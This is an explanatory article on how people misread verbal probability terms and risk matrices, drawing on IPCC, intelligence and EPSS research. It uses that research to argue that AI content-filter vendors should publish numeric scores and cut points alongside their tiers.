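The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings, such as above 90% for "very likely" and below 10% for "very unlikely". *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 volunteers from a university community read sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability that its authors had in mind. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%.

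Some readers saw only the words, some could also click to see the official scale, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each word. Among readers without printed ranges, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%. One of the three sentences behind this figure says it is very unlikely that heat waves will *not* become more frequent, so some people may have misread the double negative. Printing the ranges lowered the median to 17%, and across the four main terms it cut the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

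*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme words.

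Organisations don't agree on the words either. The table combines scales from *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) and from Mandel and Irwin. The last column shows the ranges that Ho and colleagues derived from how American survey participants used the words.

| Term | IPCC | US National Intelligence Council | UK Defence Intelligence | NATO | American readers |
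|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) likely | Over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | Over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 60–90% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 10–40% | 15–40% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | Under 10% | 5–20% | Under 10% | Under 10% | 0–15% |

The American range for "unlikely" starts at 20%, where the British one ends. The British scale also has gaps, with no word for a probability between 85% and 90%.

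Ho and colleagues then tested the ranges based on readers' ordinary usage on people in the UK and Australia. Only 25 to 27% of their estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges, even though they had the IPCC's scale in front of them, compared with 41 to 50% for the ranges based on ordinary usage. Part of the improvement comes from wider bands for the extreme words, since a 25-point band includes more answers than a 10-point one.

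These studies matter mainly when a person chooses a setting or reviews a flagged text, since only a person can misread a label. But if a deployer misreads "low" in the settings menu, that mistake affects every text the filter processes. The studies didn't test how people interpret "negligible", the label attached to a probability score of 0.229 in Google's sample output. If that score is calibrated, the text would be "unlikely" to be harmful on the US intelligence scale, two steps above the lowest category.

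Cut points that match ordinary usage can also be wrong for blocking. The children's tutor needs a boundary at 1%, but most people would call a 2% chance low, and someone who sees "low" may well let the text through. A vendor could avoid this by naming settings after their purpose, such as "for young children", and printing the probability range next to the name.

### Where to print the numbers

Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned 924 people to read statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. They measured how much each person's probability range for a word overlapped with the official range.

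| Format | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Word only | 32% |
| Word with a link to the full scale | 39% |
| Word with a pop-up range when the mouse hovers over it | 40% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% |

The link did little because only 47% of the people who had it clicked it, and those who did looked up the scale for about two of the eight statements. A vendor that explains its tiers on a separate documentation page should expect developers to use that page about as little, although they may be more diligent than survey volunteers.

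Adding a word to a number may add nothing. Mandel and Irwin gave 1,202 people a fictional forecast about displaced civilians, using words, numerical ranges or both. Both formats with numbers worked better than words alone, but the combination worked no better than the range alone. They also cite a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk of side effects far more when a word like "common" accompanied "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw only the number.

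The number of categories can change people's reactions too. ESRI, an Irish research institute, tested maps of the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Adding a "moderate" category to a map that had only high and low made people in the moderate areas perceive more risk. A reviewer might similarly take a text more seriously because a filter has three tiers instead of two. ESRI also found that telling people that 1 in 5 homes in their area was likely to have a problem worked better than telling them they were at high risk.

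### Can people use a risk matrix?

Tiers of severity are harder to read than tiers of probability, because the reader also has to know how much worse each level is. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested this. The experiments used the probability bands from the UK's National Risk Register, which run from under 0.2% to over 25%, with each boundary five times as high as the one before. The researchers told participants they were looking at hypothetical flood risks.

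In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices. Eighteen of the questions involved comparing risks, such as judging which of two had fallen more. People with the standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and those with the text got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Only a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did reliably better than the text, and its average was just 7.75.

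The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested different numbers on the axes. Half saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone had read that each level was five times the one before, but the second group averaged 10.4 correct answers and the first averaged 7.6. The benefit remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the axis. The UK used the matrix with growing cells in its 2020 register, according to the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group that ran the experiments.

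The participants were members of the public comparing one or two risks at a time, so experienced safety managers might do better. Still, the results are a reason to worry about severity scales like Azure's, because people can easily read evenly spaced levels as proportions. Labels such as 1, 10 and 100 would be clearer, but only if somebody knew that each level was ten times as bad as the last. The researchers could declare that ratio in their experiment, but no filter vendor has published one. Sutherland and colleagues also acknowledge that such labels could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is.

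### The same argument in software security

Security teams have argued in public about whether to publish tiers or probabilities. Companies have far more flaws in their software than they can fix at once. The traditional way to prioritise them, according to CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity. Since 2021, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) has estimated the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs both systems. It stresses in its user guide, *What is EPSS?*, that EPSS improves the measurement of only one part of the risk.

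Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*, studied 25,159 software flaws, only a few percent of which attackers exploited within a year. Fixing flaws in order of their predicted probability of exploitation took 29% to 86% less work than fixing those above a CVSS severity threshold, depending on the threshold, for the same coverage of exploited flaws. Coverage counts every exploited flaw equally, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage either method would prevent.

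EPSS publishes no labels, and Romanosky and Jacobs explain why in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*. They concede that probabilities are hard to interpret, since most people don't know what to make of a flaw with a score of 0.212. Labels would be easier to understand, but no boundary between medium and high is right for everyone. Labels also prevent further calculation, since nobody could work out from 30 "low" ratings how likely attackers are to exploit at least one of a server's 30 flaws.

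Romanosky and Jacobs also object that a cut-off at 0.5 would separate scores of 0.499 and 0.501 as sharply as scores of 0.001 and 0.999. This argument is much weaker than their objection to universal boundaries, because anyone who has to decide whether to fix a flaw needs a cut-off somewhere, and a mistake about a score right next to the best threshold makes almost no difference. The objection to universal boundaries applies equally to harm filters.

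EPSS adds a percentile to make its probabilities easier to understand. For example, "15.3% (92nd)" means that a flaw has a 15.3% chance of exploitation and ranks at the 92nd percentile of all published flaws. In 2022, even a 10% probability was higher than the scores of about 88% of flaws. A filter's deployer could calculate percentiles from its own scores to find, say, the riskiest 1% of messages for human review. A vendor's percentile would be less useful, since there is no public list of all texts to rank against.

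CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, partly defends labels. Its decision scheme, SSVC, sorts flaws into a few categories that lead to actions. In *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points*, CERT/CC quotes the argument against labels and agrees that a data provider should avoid losing information early. But it considers labels useful for someone who has to choose among a few options, so it offers several ready-made sets of cut points and lets users write their own.

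CERT/CC's worked example divides EPSS scores into five groups, with cutoffs at 30%, 55%, 75% and 90%. It then combines these groups with whether exploit code or attacks are known and whether the flaw is on a US government list of exploited flaws. This produces a 30-row table that a team can read, debate and automate. If a flaw isn't on the list and has no known exploit code, a score above 90% still puts it in the "active" category, while a score between 75% and 90% moves it up only one step.

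These cut points have the same weakness as a filter's lowest tier. By Romanosky and Jacobs's figures, well over 88% of flaws would score below 30%, so for most flaws the EPSS score would hardly affect the outcome. But a team that notices this can choose lower cut points, because it still has the scores. A separate CERT/CC guide uses the percentiles to adjust the priority that SSVC assigns. A Gemini API user can't move the cut points between tiers or use percentiles.

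### What nobody can observe

FIRST can check EPSS scores against outcomes, an advantage that harm filters lack. Of the flaws that score 10% today, attackers should exploit about one in ten within 30 days, and FIRST can count how many they do. The count is imperfect, because an attack that none of the data providers detects presumably counts as no attack. CERT/CC points out that anyone giving a probability has to specify what it is the probability of, and criticises EPSS for relying on opaque data that a couple of key members could withdraw.

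With a filter, there are usually no outcomes to count. Few people report what they did with a chatbot's answer, and there is no fixed period after which an answer has proved harmless. Blocking an answer also prevents anyone from observing whether it would have caused harm. EPSS mostly avoids this problem because when one company fixes a flaw, attackers still target companies that haven't, so exploitation can still be observed.

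Vendors can test a filter's estimate of the probability that a text breaks a policy, because annotators can judge whether it does, but nobody can check a severity score of 0.43 against later injuries. Budescu and colleagues recommend matching the precision of a message to the precision of the evidence. By that rule, a filter should give the probability as a number and severity as one of a few levels with written definitions and examples, at least until someone can measure the harm.

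### Publishing both

A vendor can serve both kinds of deployer by returning the score along with the tier and the cut points. Deployers who like the preset tiers could keep using them, and the others could set their own thresholds. The vendor has to supply the score because deployers can't recover it from a tier. Google's enterprise platform already returns both for Gemini models, so adding scores to the Gemini API would presumably take little work.

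Studies of readers suggest that the range should appear in the settings menu itself, since half of the people in Wintle and colleagues' experiment never opened a separate table. Reviewers who see individual texts may be better off with the number alone, because the word adds no accuracy and might make them overestimate the risk. Vendors should print narrow ranges only when they have evidence for them, because readers believe them. When Budescu and colleagues narrowed the printed range for "very likely", readers' own ranges shrank from 23 percentage points to 11.

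Some deployers will treat a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of harm whether or not the vendor has calibrated it. A vendor that can't calibrate its scores should therefore publish what it measured for each tier. For example, it could report that 12% of the texts rated medium broke its policy, in a test where 5% of all texts did. A deployer with a base rate of 0.5% could then estimate that about 1.3% of its own medium texts are harmful, if its traffic otherwise resembles the test.
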